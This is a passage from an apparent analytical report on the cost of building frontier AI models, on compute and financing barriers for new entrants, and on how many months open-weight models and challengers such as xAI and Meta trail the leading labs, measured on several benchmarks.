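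Economists often call the second outcome the Jevons paradox, after a nineteenth-century argument about coal. The essay treats the comparison with caution, because most studies of modern energy markets find that efficiency reduces total consumption. Whether AI differs depends on how readily buyers substitute it for other things, especially human labour, as it gets cheaper. Spending on all computing hardware is about 0.6 per cent of American GDP, while wages and other pay are about 60 per cent, so AI could replace a lot of other spending.

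The history of computing supports both sides. The cost of a calculation fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006, and for most of that time spending on computers grew as a share of the economy, reaching about 1 per cent in 2000. After the dot-com crash that share fell, even though computers kept getting cheaper. Someone who already has a good phone gets little from a second one, and AI spending could likewise level off once everyone has a model that is good enough for routine work.

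The essay's main evidence is that spending on AI compute grew more than a thousandfold while methods improved rapidly. Efficiency gains therefore did not reduce total spending, but they may not have caused its growth, since competition among developers and enthusiasm among investors would also have raised it. Prices in 2026 are a better test. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said in November that the price of AI output had fallen nearly 60 per cent since May and that customers were using all the chips Nvidia had supplied to cloud companies, according to *英伟达披露 GPU 租赁价格上涨*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Kress has a commercial interest in reporting strong demand, but the rise in chip rental prices is consistent with her account. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) had described the same pattern in April, with usage growing faster than the cost of computing fell.

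A rebound hurts an entrant because a leader that learns to do the same work with half the chips uses the other half for more work instead of releasing it onto the market.

### Waiting times and advance orders

Money takes time to turn into working chips, and larger sums take longer. Epoch AI estimated these waiting times from mid-2025 conditions:

| Investment in compute | What the developer must do | Typical wait |
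|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About 6 months |
| About $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Build a very large data centre or a power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| About $30 billion | Have a chip factory upgraded | About 2 years |
| About $300 billion | Have a new chip factory built | 4 to 5 years |

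As a rule of thumb, every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year. Determined builders can beat these times. xAI finished the first phase of its Colossus data centre in 122 days, and Quartz (2026) reported that the target for its successor was a gigawatt in 12 months. But the time in the first row looks too short after demand for rental chips surged in 2026.

Epoch AI expected longer waits to slow the growth of compute soon, but the leading labs' growth had not slowed by late 2026. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion in 2026, triple its 2025 figure.

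Leaders avoid much of the wait by ordering early. Anthropic says it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and its updated prospectus lists $895.4 billion in data-centre commitments through 2045, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*. An earlier draft listed $518 billion, about 80 per cent of which Anthropic could not cancel or had to pay whether or not it used the capacity, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*.

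These contracts give Anthropic a place in the queue that an entrant cannot quickly buy, but they are also very risky. Tom's Hardware calculated that the five largest deals would cost about $103 billion a year on average once suppliers deliver everything, more than twice Anthropic's annualized second-quarter revenue. If demand falls short, Anthropic may have to give up or resell capacity, and an entrant that waited could rent chips cheaply. So far, Anthropic has had too little compute rather than too much. When it runs out, it buys short-term compute at a higher unit price, competing with newcomers for the same chips.

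The leaders are also growing faster than their suppliers. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled that year. The computing power of newly sold chips has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If two companies that together held a fifth of the world's compute quadrupled it every year while the total tripled, they would have about 80 per cent after five years. Their growth would have to slow towards the chip industry's well before then. An entrant would face a tighter market until that happened, but afterwards the leaders would pull away more slowly.

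### The price of 100,000 chips

A cluster of 100,000 advanced chips was enough for one of the largest training runs of 2025. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026) lists the H100 at $25,000 to $35,000, so 100,000 of them would cost $2.5 billion to $3.5 billion, not including servers, networking and a building.

A data centre with one gigawatt of Nvidia's newer GB200 systems would cost $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's cost model. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 of these chips, which needs about 180 megawatts, would cost roughly $7 billion. With the purchase cost spread over several years and running costs included, Epoch AI estimates an annual cost of $8.5 million per megawatt, or about $1.5 billion a year for the cluster.

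Renting 100,000 B200s for a year at Nebius's list price would cost $7.4 billion, nearly five times as much as owning them. Nobody renting on that scale would pay the list price, and an owner has to keep the chips in use for years to get the lower cost. Still, the gap shows that entrants pay much more for the speed and flexibility of renting than established companies pay to own their hardware.

### Two budgets for a late start

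Denain and Wu convert a training run into dollars by dividing its FLOP by the useful work that one chip does in an hour, then multiplying by the hourly rent:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. At 30 per cent utilisation, an H100 does about 1.07 × 10^18 useful operations an hour. A run of 10^26 FLOP therefore takes 94 million chip-hours and costs about $420 million at Nebius's price of $4.50 per chip-hour.

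To match a leading model from a year earlier, an entrant that starts in December 2026 has to reproduce a run of about 10^26 FLOP. The estimate assumes that a year of better methods cuts this to a third, and that the entrant can be as lean as MiniMax, which put 23 per cent of its research compute into the final run. To match the present frontier, the entrant needs about 5 × 10^26 FLOP if the largest runs grew fivefold in 2026. Better methods don't reduce this figure, because the leader has them too. For this case, the final run is assumed to take 10 per cent of research compute, as it did at OpenAI. In both cases, staff and other costs are assumed to add 50 per cent to the cost of compute, in line with Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending.

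| | Year-old model | Present frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Final run | 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
| H100-hours for the final run | 31 million | 470 million |
| H100s needed to finish in 100 days | 13,000 | 195,000 |
| Cost of the final run | $140 million | $2.1 billion |
| Experiments and unreleased models | $470 million | $19 billion |
| Staff and other costs | $300 million | $11 billion |
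| Total before serving customers | $0.9 billion | $32 billion |

These figures are rough, and cheaper rent would lower both columns. The frontier total of $21 billion is roughly in line with what leaders spend. If OpenAI split its $50 billion compute budget for 2026 evenly between research and serving, as it did in 2025, it would spend $25 billion on research.

The first budget could be much smaller. If an entrant needs only a twentieth of the original compute after a year, as some estimates of catch-up progress suggest, the final run costs about $21 million and the total is about $140 million. Distillation could provide some of that saving. After reviewing the evidence, Epoch AI leans slightly towards a severalfold gain for models with broad abilities, but doubts that distillation would cover a tenfold gap. For comparison, MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute over a year and Z.ai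 spent $216 million.

An entrant could rent or buy what it needs for the cheaper project within months. The frontier project would need a very large data centre, which takes two or three years to build, and the leaders will keep advancing in that time. If their training runs keep growing fivefold a year, matching the frontier of December 2027 will take five times as much physical compute as matching today's. Even if chips delivered 1.4 times as much compute per dollar by then, the cost of research compute would rise from $21 billion to $75 billion.

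### Who can pay

Large technology companies are the most likely entrants because they already own much of the hardware. Google had about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and about half of its machine-learning compute went to its cloud business. Such a company can move chips from cloud customers to its own AI work without waiting for new ones, though it loses the rental income. Even these companies are nearing the limit of what they can fund from their own income. Epoch AI projected in June that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

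A start-up has to persuade other people to pay. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when it had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue. In one part of the programme, lenders committed $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys Google-designed chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The chip supplier Broadcom promised to cover much of the loss on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Most of the debt that Broadcom backs pays 5.75 per cent interest, while the debt it doesn't back pays 8.5 per cent. Broadcom's promise explains only part of that difference, because the lenders it backs are also repaid first.

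Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. This is convincing for Anthropic but harder to extend to a newcomer. Anthropic already had billions in extremely fast-growing revenue and suppliers that would profit if it expanded. According to Epoch AI (2026), the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion between January and August 2026. A start-up with a good idea and no customers can probably raise the money to build a model a year behind the frontier. To borrow enough to compete at the frontier, it would need backing from a supplier or a technology group, which would gain influence over its choice of chips and perhaps over the company itself.

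Governments have a different reason to enter. In June 2026 the United States required Anthropic to get licences before giving foreigners access to its two most advanced models, and Anthropic withdrew them worldwide because it could not quickly tell which users were foreign. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, argue that other countries can no longer count on access to such models, but that only a handful can train their own at the leaders' pace. They cite estimates that frontier costs grow by a factor of 2 to 3.5 a year and that two countries control about 90 per cent of the relevant compute. A rich state might find $32 billion once, but at those growth rates it would need $64 billion to $112 billion the following year.

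Electricity is a further obstacle. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* calculates that 30 gigawatts of AI data centres would take about 25 per cent of Japan's generating capacity, 50 per cent of France's and 90 per cent of Britain's. These countries could manage a few one-gigawatt sites, so they could still host a serious developer.

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller states negotiate guaranteed access, run models on their own hardware, keep open-weight models as a fallback and share capacity with their neighbours. Most of these measures would cost closer to the cheaper budget than to the frontier one. They would protect a country against losing access, but would not give it the best model.

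### Pooling scattered chips

Some start-ups hope to avoid needing a giant data centre by combining chips that many different people own. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) calls this decentralised training, in which independent contributors supply the chips and no central organisation controls the run. The paper distinguishes it from distributed training, in which one company coordinates several of its own data centres, as leading companies already do.

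Both rely on data parallelism. Each site holds a copy of the model, trains it on a different part of the data, and combines its changes with those of the other sites. Traditionally the copies had to synchronise constantly over very fast connections. Newer methods let each site work alone for longer and can cut communication up to 500-fold, which makes an ordinary internet connection usable. The sites training INTELLECT-1, a model from the start-up Prime Intellect, synchronised only once every 38 minutes.

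INTELLECT-1 has 10 billion parameters and was trained on about a trillion tokens, which implies roughly 6 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute. The final run in the year-old budget above is about 550 times as large. Kryś and colleagues found that models trained this way did worse on tests than others of similar size, though their developers mainly wanted to show that the method could work. By mid-2025, the leading start-ups in the field had raised about $145 million in total, less than Z.ai spent on research compute in a year.

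Volunteers can assemble a lot of hardware. Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins, had about 280,000 graphics chips at its peak. But many were consumer chips, and protein simulations are far easier to split into independent pieces than the training of a large model. Kryś and colleagues leave open how large a decentralised training run could become.

Pooling chips removes the need to put them all in one place, which could save an entrant years of construction. It does not reduce the number of operations in the training run, and someone still has to supply the chips and electricity. Leading companies can also adopt any technique that works, and they have far more chips to connect. Decentralised training is more promising for post-training, which can tolerate slow connections better, so a group without a data centre might start from an open-weight model and improve it.

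## How many months the best open models are behind

With around $1 billion, an entrant might build a model about a year behind the frontier. The best open-weight models have stayed closer. Most measurements from 2026 put them three to seven months behind the best closed models, although tests with secret questions suggest eight to ten. Researchers can trace this lag back to 2023, the longest record of AI developers catching up, because anyone can download and test an open-weight model and its release date is public.

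### How to calculate a lag

Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, become too easy within a few years, so a long comparison needs a scale that combines many of them. Epoch AI built one called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains how it works. Each model has a single level of capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. The difficulty is the capability a model needs to score 50 per cent, and the slope is how steeply scores rise around that point. In the standard version of this method:

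expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Epoch AI estimates each model's capability, and each benchmark's difficulty and slope, by finding the values that best fit all the known scores. This puts models on a single scale, so two can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150 on this scale, and GPT-5.5, from April 2026, scores 158.

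In May 2026, Epoch AI used the index to estimate the lag of open-weight models since the start of the year. For every day between 1 January and 28 May, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Take the open-weight model with the highest ECI score so far.
2. Look back through the models that have held the overall record, and find the last day on which the record holder was not significantly better.
3. Count the days since then.

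The average lag over the whole period was four months. ECI scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as having caught up if the model beat an earlier record holder in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. Under a stricter rule, which required the open model to have the higher score outright, the average lag was six months.

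Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, shows how this happens. It scored 151.6, above GPT-5 but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was released on 18 November 2025 and scored 153.5. Counting from that date, Kimi K2.6 was 191 days behind on 28 May, or just over six months. But if the resampling treats Gemini 3 Pro and the similar GPT-5.2 as tied with Kimi K2.6, the count starts from the release of Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February, and the lag is 112 days.

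The six-month figure is probably closer to the real gap. Open models were on average 8 ECI points behind, and the frontier had taken about eight months to gain that many points, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

Epoch AI had made a similar estimate in October 2025, covering the period since January 2023. It averaged over levels of capability instead of days and found a lag of 3.5 months, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.1 to 5.3. Four months is well inside that interval, so the two estimates don't show that the gap grew. The lag also varied widely around the average. Open models took about 14 months to match GPT-4, with DeepSeek-V2, while Meta's Llama 3.1-405B briefly matched the best closed model of mid-2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

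*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a simpler rule. It measures the time from the first day a publicly available closed model had an equal or higher score to the day the open model's weights became public. Scores are on the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Weights released | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
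| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Ergo | Amazon | December 2026 | 175 days |

After a release, the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open model in the world and was 93 days behind (about three months). The best American open model, Ergo, was 177 days behind (about six months). A measurement taken just after a strong release will look better for open models than one taken just before it. Epoch AI's daily average avoids this problem.

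The browser maker Mozilla estimated a lag of 4.4 months using a different method, based on METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its figure is close to Epoch AI's.

### How long until a challenger reaches today's frontier

All these lags measure how long challengers took to match a level the leader had already reached. The time a challenger will need to reach the leader's current level has to be forecast, and it can be much longer.

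In July 2026, scaling01 calculated both for Kimi K3. The model's preliminary ECI score was 155.5, which the frontier had passed 4.4 to 5.3 months earlier. The strongest model Anthropic had announced by then was Claude Mythos Preview, launched in April for selected partners, with an estimated score of 161. scaling01 extended the trend of the best Chinese models and expected one to reach 161 in March 2027, 11 months after the launch of Mythos Preview, with a 90 per cent range of about 9 to 14 months. The separate trends for Moonshot and Z.ai gave a gap of just under nine months.

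Moonshot may have been faster than that. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public in June, scores 160 on the ECI, almost the same as the estimate for Mythos Preview. On the index that Raschka uses, Kimi K3.1 Pro was already ahead of Fable 5 when Moonshot released its weights, seven months after Mythos Preview's launch. Because the two indexes differ, this is only a rough check.

Forecasts of when open models will catch up are even less reliable. Mozilla calculated that the length of tasks open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates held, the gap would disappear in roughly a year. But on the ECI, scaling01's trend lines for Chinese and American models never cross.

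### Cyberattacks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking skills directly, using both short tasks and long simulated attacks, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026).

The 70 short tasks tested individual skills, such as reverse engineering and cryptography, and each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

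The main long test was a simulated break-in to a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI ran each model ten times. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best hacking models even when it was new.

Open models were further behind on long attacks than on short tasks. AISI considers the long tests weaker evidence because it had fewer of them. It also couldn't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't carry out a long plan.

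These lags of four to seven months were shorter than the six to ten months AISI had found for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI did not assume that the lag would keep shrinking, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made unusually large jumps in April 2026. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on a version of the ECI for cybersecurity. The tests differ, so this doesn't prove that the gap widened again, but the April jumps would have had that effect.

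A model half a year behind can still do a lot of damage. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists another October test, in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six versions whose users hadn't yet received the fixes. Each attack cost about $1,000. Low prices also let an attacker make more attempts. At list prices, AISI's longest runs cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

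### Three eras, each with a faster chase

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide the history of AI models into three eras instead of measuring every model on one scale, arguing that each benchmark suits the period it was made for. At the start of each era, one company makes a breakthrough and jumps ahead, and the others then work out what it did and copy it.

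For each era, Cloutier and colleagues chose a few typical benchmarks, set the best result on each to 100, and averaged the scores. They then timed how long open models took to match the era's first important closed model:

| Era | Typical tests | Closed model to match | Open model that matched it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling, 2022–24 | School maths, short programs, trivia, multiple choice | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1-405B | About 17 months |
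| Reasoning, 2024–25 | Competition maths, very hard exam questions | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 8.5 months |
| Agents, since 2025 | Command-line work, web research, banking tasks, software engineering | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months |

The first time is measured from March 2023, when OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to outside developers. The first open challenger also started closer to the closed model in the reasoning era than in the early scaling era. Llama 2 70B scored 35.8 points below GPT-3.5 Turbo (39.9 against 75.7), while the original DeepSeek-R1 scored 12.1 points below o1-preview.

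The halving rests on three cases and depends on which models are compared. GPT-5.2 came out less than three weeks after Claude Opus 4.5 and scored higher on the same tests. GLM-5.2 took six months to beat GPT-5.2. With GPT-5.2 as the model to match, the time to catch up fell from 8.5 months to 6, a drop of about 30% rather than half.

The result for the reasoning era also depends on the tests. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* uses WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models solve by writing programs. In the 11 months after o1-preview's release, no open model, including the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, caught up with it on WeirdML.

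Matching the first model of an era is also easier than matching the current leader. By the time DeepSeek-R1 caught up with o1-preview on the tests Cloutier and colleagues chose, OpenAI had already released o3. The newsletter Interconnects says open models are in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible.

### Why one model can have several lags

Kimi K3 was about 1.5 months behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, three months behind on the same company's Progress Index, and about five months behind on the ECI. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

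Part of the reason is that K3 was better at some things than others. The benchmarks in Moonshot's announcement also favoured some skills. As scaling01 points out, 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent work, and none tested cybersecurity or very long documents. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026), K3 was far behind the frontier in hacking in a British government test. Open models are also weak at spatial reasoning, and were about seven months behind on Epoch AI's test of assembling IKEA furniture from photographs.

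Developers can also tune a model to tests whose questions are public. Even without training on the answers, they can build thousands of practice tasks that resemble the benchmark, which raises the model's score more than its general ability. Researchers who compared 17 benchmarks in 2026 found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. For each benchmark, they measured the time from when a closed model first passed a given score, such as 50 per cent, to when an open model did. They found that the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since then, the opposite of the trend that Cloutier and colleagues describe.

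The private figure may be somewhat too high. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose faulty setups can lower the scores. Testers also tend to try more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances at a lucky early result. OpenAI also had access to some of the supposedly private FrontierMath problems.

Still, Artificial Analysis saw a similar effect when it rebuilt its Intelligence Index in October 2026. The new version gives 60 per cent of the weight to tests with private questions or hidden answers. The best open model was 3 points behind the leader on the old version and 12 points behind on the new one, according to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026). The new version also gives more weight to agent work, so the hidden material may not explain the whole change. Kimi K3.1 Pro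 came first on one coding test but scored only 37 per cent on a set of hard exam questions, compared with 68 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5.

A month of lag also represents a larger capability gap when the frontier moves faster. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi guessed that K3 was six months behind overall, fewer than earlier Chinese models, but added that "the months are denser now." ECI scores are consistent with this. The frontier score rose by about 1.1 points a month between August 2025 and April 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that it then rose about twice as fast until November, when Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174. At that speed, a four-month lag is about as large a capability gap as an eight-month lag was before.

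### Finished models that nobody outside can use

Every measurement here starts the clock when a closed model becomes available, but its developer may have finished it months earlier. The lag between the finished models is:

true lag = measured lag + leader's release delay − challenger's release delay

Cloutier and colleagues write that OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it, and estimate that if Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, it waited 114 days before releasing Fable 5. scaling01 thinks Fable 5 is probably a smaller model distilled from Mythos. Amazon's Ergo matched Fable 5 after 175 days. Adding the 114 days gives 289 days, or nine and a half months, minus however long Amazon waited to release Ergo. This is a rough illustration, because Fable 5 and Mythos are different models.

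Leading labs may delay a release for safety testing, for commercial reasons or because they are unsure what the law allows. These delays make the lags look shorter than they are, but they probably don't explain why the lags have fallen since 2023, because GPT-4's delay was almost twice as long as the estimated delay for Mythos.

### Whose lag it is

The best open-weight model has come from a different company every few months, so the series shows only how far behind the leading open developer is at any moment. A typical open developer is further behind than that. In AISI's long test, for example, V4-Pro did worse than GLM-5.2.

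Many of these developers are also established, wealthy companies. Meta, Google, Alibaba and Amazon have all released open-weight models, as has OpenAI, with gpt-oss in 2025. When Llama 3.1-405B matched the frontier in 2024, Meta, one of the world's richest companies, had used an estimated 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train it. That was more than the 2.7 × 10^25 that Epoch AI estimates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model. The Chinese developers who later led the series had far less compute, so an average over both groups can't show how quickly a newcomer with limited compute would catch up.

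The series also leaves out challengers' closed models, such as xAI's and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. It can overstate the lag even for companies that publish weights. Artificial Analysis tested Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, before the weights came out on 4 November, so Moonshot itself was less than 64 days behind.

The lag is longer for people who want to run a model on their own hardware, because most of them don't have hardware that can run the best open models. In Mozilla's September comparison, the best open model that fits on one server was 10 points below the top of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and the best that fits on a single GPU was 23 points below.

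## Challengers with money: xAI and Meta

Elon Musk's xAI and Mark Zuckerberg's Meta show how fast a challenger can move when money is almost no obstacle. Both could raise tens of billions of dollars and, as American companies, buy as many Nvidia chips as the market would supply. xAI started from nothing in 2023 and had one of the world's best models two years later. Meta nearly matched the frontier in 2024 but then fell more than a year behind, even though it kept spending. Both got close to the leaders again in the second half of 2026, but neither had overtaken them by December.

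### From an empty factory to first place

Musk founded xAI a few months after ChatGPT launched. The company released its first model, Grok-1, in November 2023. On xAI's own tests, Grok-1 beat GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, but scored well below GPT-4. It therefore lagged the frontier by between eight months and a year.

In 2024 xAI turned an empty factory in Memphis, Tennessee, into the Colossus data centre. It had the first 100,000 H100 chips running in 122 days and said it doubled the number in another 92. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that a project of that cost takes one to two years. Epoch AI calculates that Colossus could have repeated the two-week training run of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, in under two hours.

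The models improved quickly too. Measured against the trend in ECI scores, xAI was 11.5 months behind the frontier just before outside developers got access to Grok 3 in April 2025, and one month behind when it released Grok 4 in July. Scientific American reported that Grok 4 came first on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, slightly ahead of the best models from Google and OpenAI. Grok 4 also led the publicly available models on ARC-AGI, two sets of abstract reasoning puzzles. The foundation that runs ARC-AGI confirmed the result on puzzles xAI had never seen, so practice on the public ones can't explain it.

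By then xAI was already building Colossus 2. The Decoder's *Semianalysis says Colossus 2 puts xAI ahead of Meta and Anthropic* describes how xAI bought a Memphis warehouse of nearly a million square feet in March 2025 and within six months had enough cooling for about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. Electricity was harder to get. Memphis residents objected to gas turbines, so xAI bought an old power plant across the state line in Mississippi, where regulators provisionally let it run turbines for up to a year without a full permit. xAI planned to install 550,000 chips, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. It earned little from customers, so most of that money had to come from investors. In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation, at an estimated 946 megawatts.

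xAI owned the largest site but had less compute than Anthropic or OpenAI, which use chips at many sites, most of them owned by others. SemiAnalysis had expected xAI to pass Anthropic by the third quarter of 2025, but by Epoch AI's count, xAI ended that year with about half of Anthropic's compute and about a third of OpenAI's.

### The second tier and back

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, took over xAI in February 2026 and later renamed it SpaceXAI. By spring its models were well behind. Artificial Analysis tested each new one, and the last column below is the time since a rival's public model first reached about the same score:

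| Model | Released in 2026 | Score | Leading public model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 30 April | 38 | GPT-5.5, 55 | At least 3 months |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July | 54 | Claude Fable 5, 60 | 2 to 3 months |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August | 61 | Claude Opus 5, 63 | 2 months |

The scores come mainly from Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI’s Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026) and *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026). The scale shifted by about two points between July and August, so the lags are approximate.

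SpaceXAI closed most of the gap with the leading labs when it released Grok 4.5. Musk wrote that the model combined a new base model of 1.5 trillion parameters with training data from Cursor, a popular programming tool, according to РБК-Україна's *Ілон Маск готує новий Grok* (2026). SpaceX had agreed to buy Cursor for $60 billion. Grok 4.6 cost $6 per million output tokens, compared with $25 for Claude Opus 5.

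The gap in August looked small partly because some tests had become too easy. Grok 4.6 scored 88.4 per cent on version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, a test of work on a computer's command line, about the same as the leading models. On the harder version 4.0, it scored 20.3 per cent, compared with 37.3 for GPT-5.6 Sol. SpaceXAI reported these figures in its launch announcement for the next model, *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026).

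Musk had predicted that Grok 4.7 would beat every model available in August. It came out on 21 September with a larger base model and a longer run of reinforcement learning. In SpaceXAI's comparison, Grok 4.7 raised the Terminal-Bench 4.0 score to 38.0 per cent, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's score in July, while Anthropic's newer Fable 5.1 scored 57.9. Fable 5.1 was ahead on four of the seven tests and Sol on two. Grok 4.7 scored 19.6 per cent on legal work, well above Fable 5.1's 6.7, and nearly matched Fable 5.1 on long office tasks.

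Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index in October with harder tests and more hidden questions, so the new scores can't be compared with those from August. In mid-November, Grok 4.7 was still SpaceXAI's best listed model and scored 35 on the new version, according to Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI* page. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported a score of 65 for the leader, Claude Fable 5.2. SpaceXAI is clearly outside the leading group on the new index.

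Musk agreed that his company was behind. On 10 November he said that the unreleased Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5 and that Grok 5 should pass Opus 5.5 in two or three months, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). If he is right, SpaceXAI will pass Opus 5.5 about four months after its release on 22 September. Anthropic had launched the stronger Fable 5.2 the day before he spoke.

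### How Meta fell behind with plenty of chips

Meta started with enormous profits, an established research group and billions of users. In July 2024 it was about five months behind the trend in ECI scores, and Llama 3.1-405B had briefly matched the leading models on some measures. In April 2025 Meta released two Llama 4 models, Maverick and Scout. They scored 18 and 13 on the version of the Intelligence Index in use a year later, when the leading models scored above 52. Meta also announced a much larger Llama 4 model, Behemoth, but never released it. By February 2026 Meta was 19.5 months behind.

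A shortage of compute can't explain Meta's lag. About half of it built up after Llama 4, while Meta had nothing better to release, so Meta was nine or ten months behind when the model launched. If both sides' spending grows at the same rate and effective compute grows 14-fold a year, the simple lag formula implies that a developer that far behind has about an eighth of the leader's compute. But Meta was one of the world's largest buyers of AI chips. SpaceXAI fits the formula much better. A company with a third of OpenAI's compute should be about five months behind, and SpaceXAI's measured lags in 2026 were mostly a little shorter.

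Zuckerberg responded by restarting Meta's AI effort. According to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks*, Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, which prepares training data, and brought in its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead the effort. Meta also used very large pay offers to recruit researchers from rival labs. The new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, spent nine months rebuilding the software and methods behind its models.

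The first result, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 and scored 52 on the index at the time, behind only models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* also reports that it was weak at professional work, scoring 1427 on GDPval-AA, compared with 1676 for GPT-5.4. Unlike the Llama models, Muse Spark was closed.

Meta released three more versions of Muse Spark by early September. On a later, harder edition of the index, the original scored 43, version 1.1 51 and version 1.2 54, according to OODA Loop's *Muse Spark 1.2*. The leader at the time had 61. Version 1.3, which only Meta's partners could use at first, came third.

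In October Meta launched Muse Wonder and a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full. Muse Wonder Full scored 56, just below Claude Opus 5.5's 58, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models*. Opus 5.5 was three weeks old, and no earlier model in the comparison had scored above 53, so Meta was only three weeks behind on this measure.

Two weeks later, the new version of the index came out, and it made both Meta's and SpaceXAI's positions look worse. The ordinary Muse Wonder scored 44, which put it 14 points below Opus 5.5, compared with 6 points on the old version. In November, Fable 5.2 raised the top score to 65.

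Ordinary users see a much smaller gap. On Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, Muse Wonder ranked fourth in the last week of November, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). Its 1512 points and Fable 5.2's 1502 were within the margin of error. No Grok model was in the top ten. A voter who asks an everyday question may get an excellent answer from either model, while the index includes scientific and programming tasks that are still too hard for both. Meta has probably caught up on everyday questions but not on these harder tasks.

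### What the money bought

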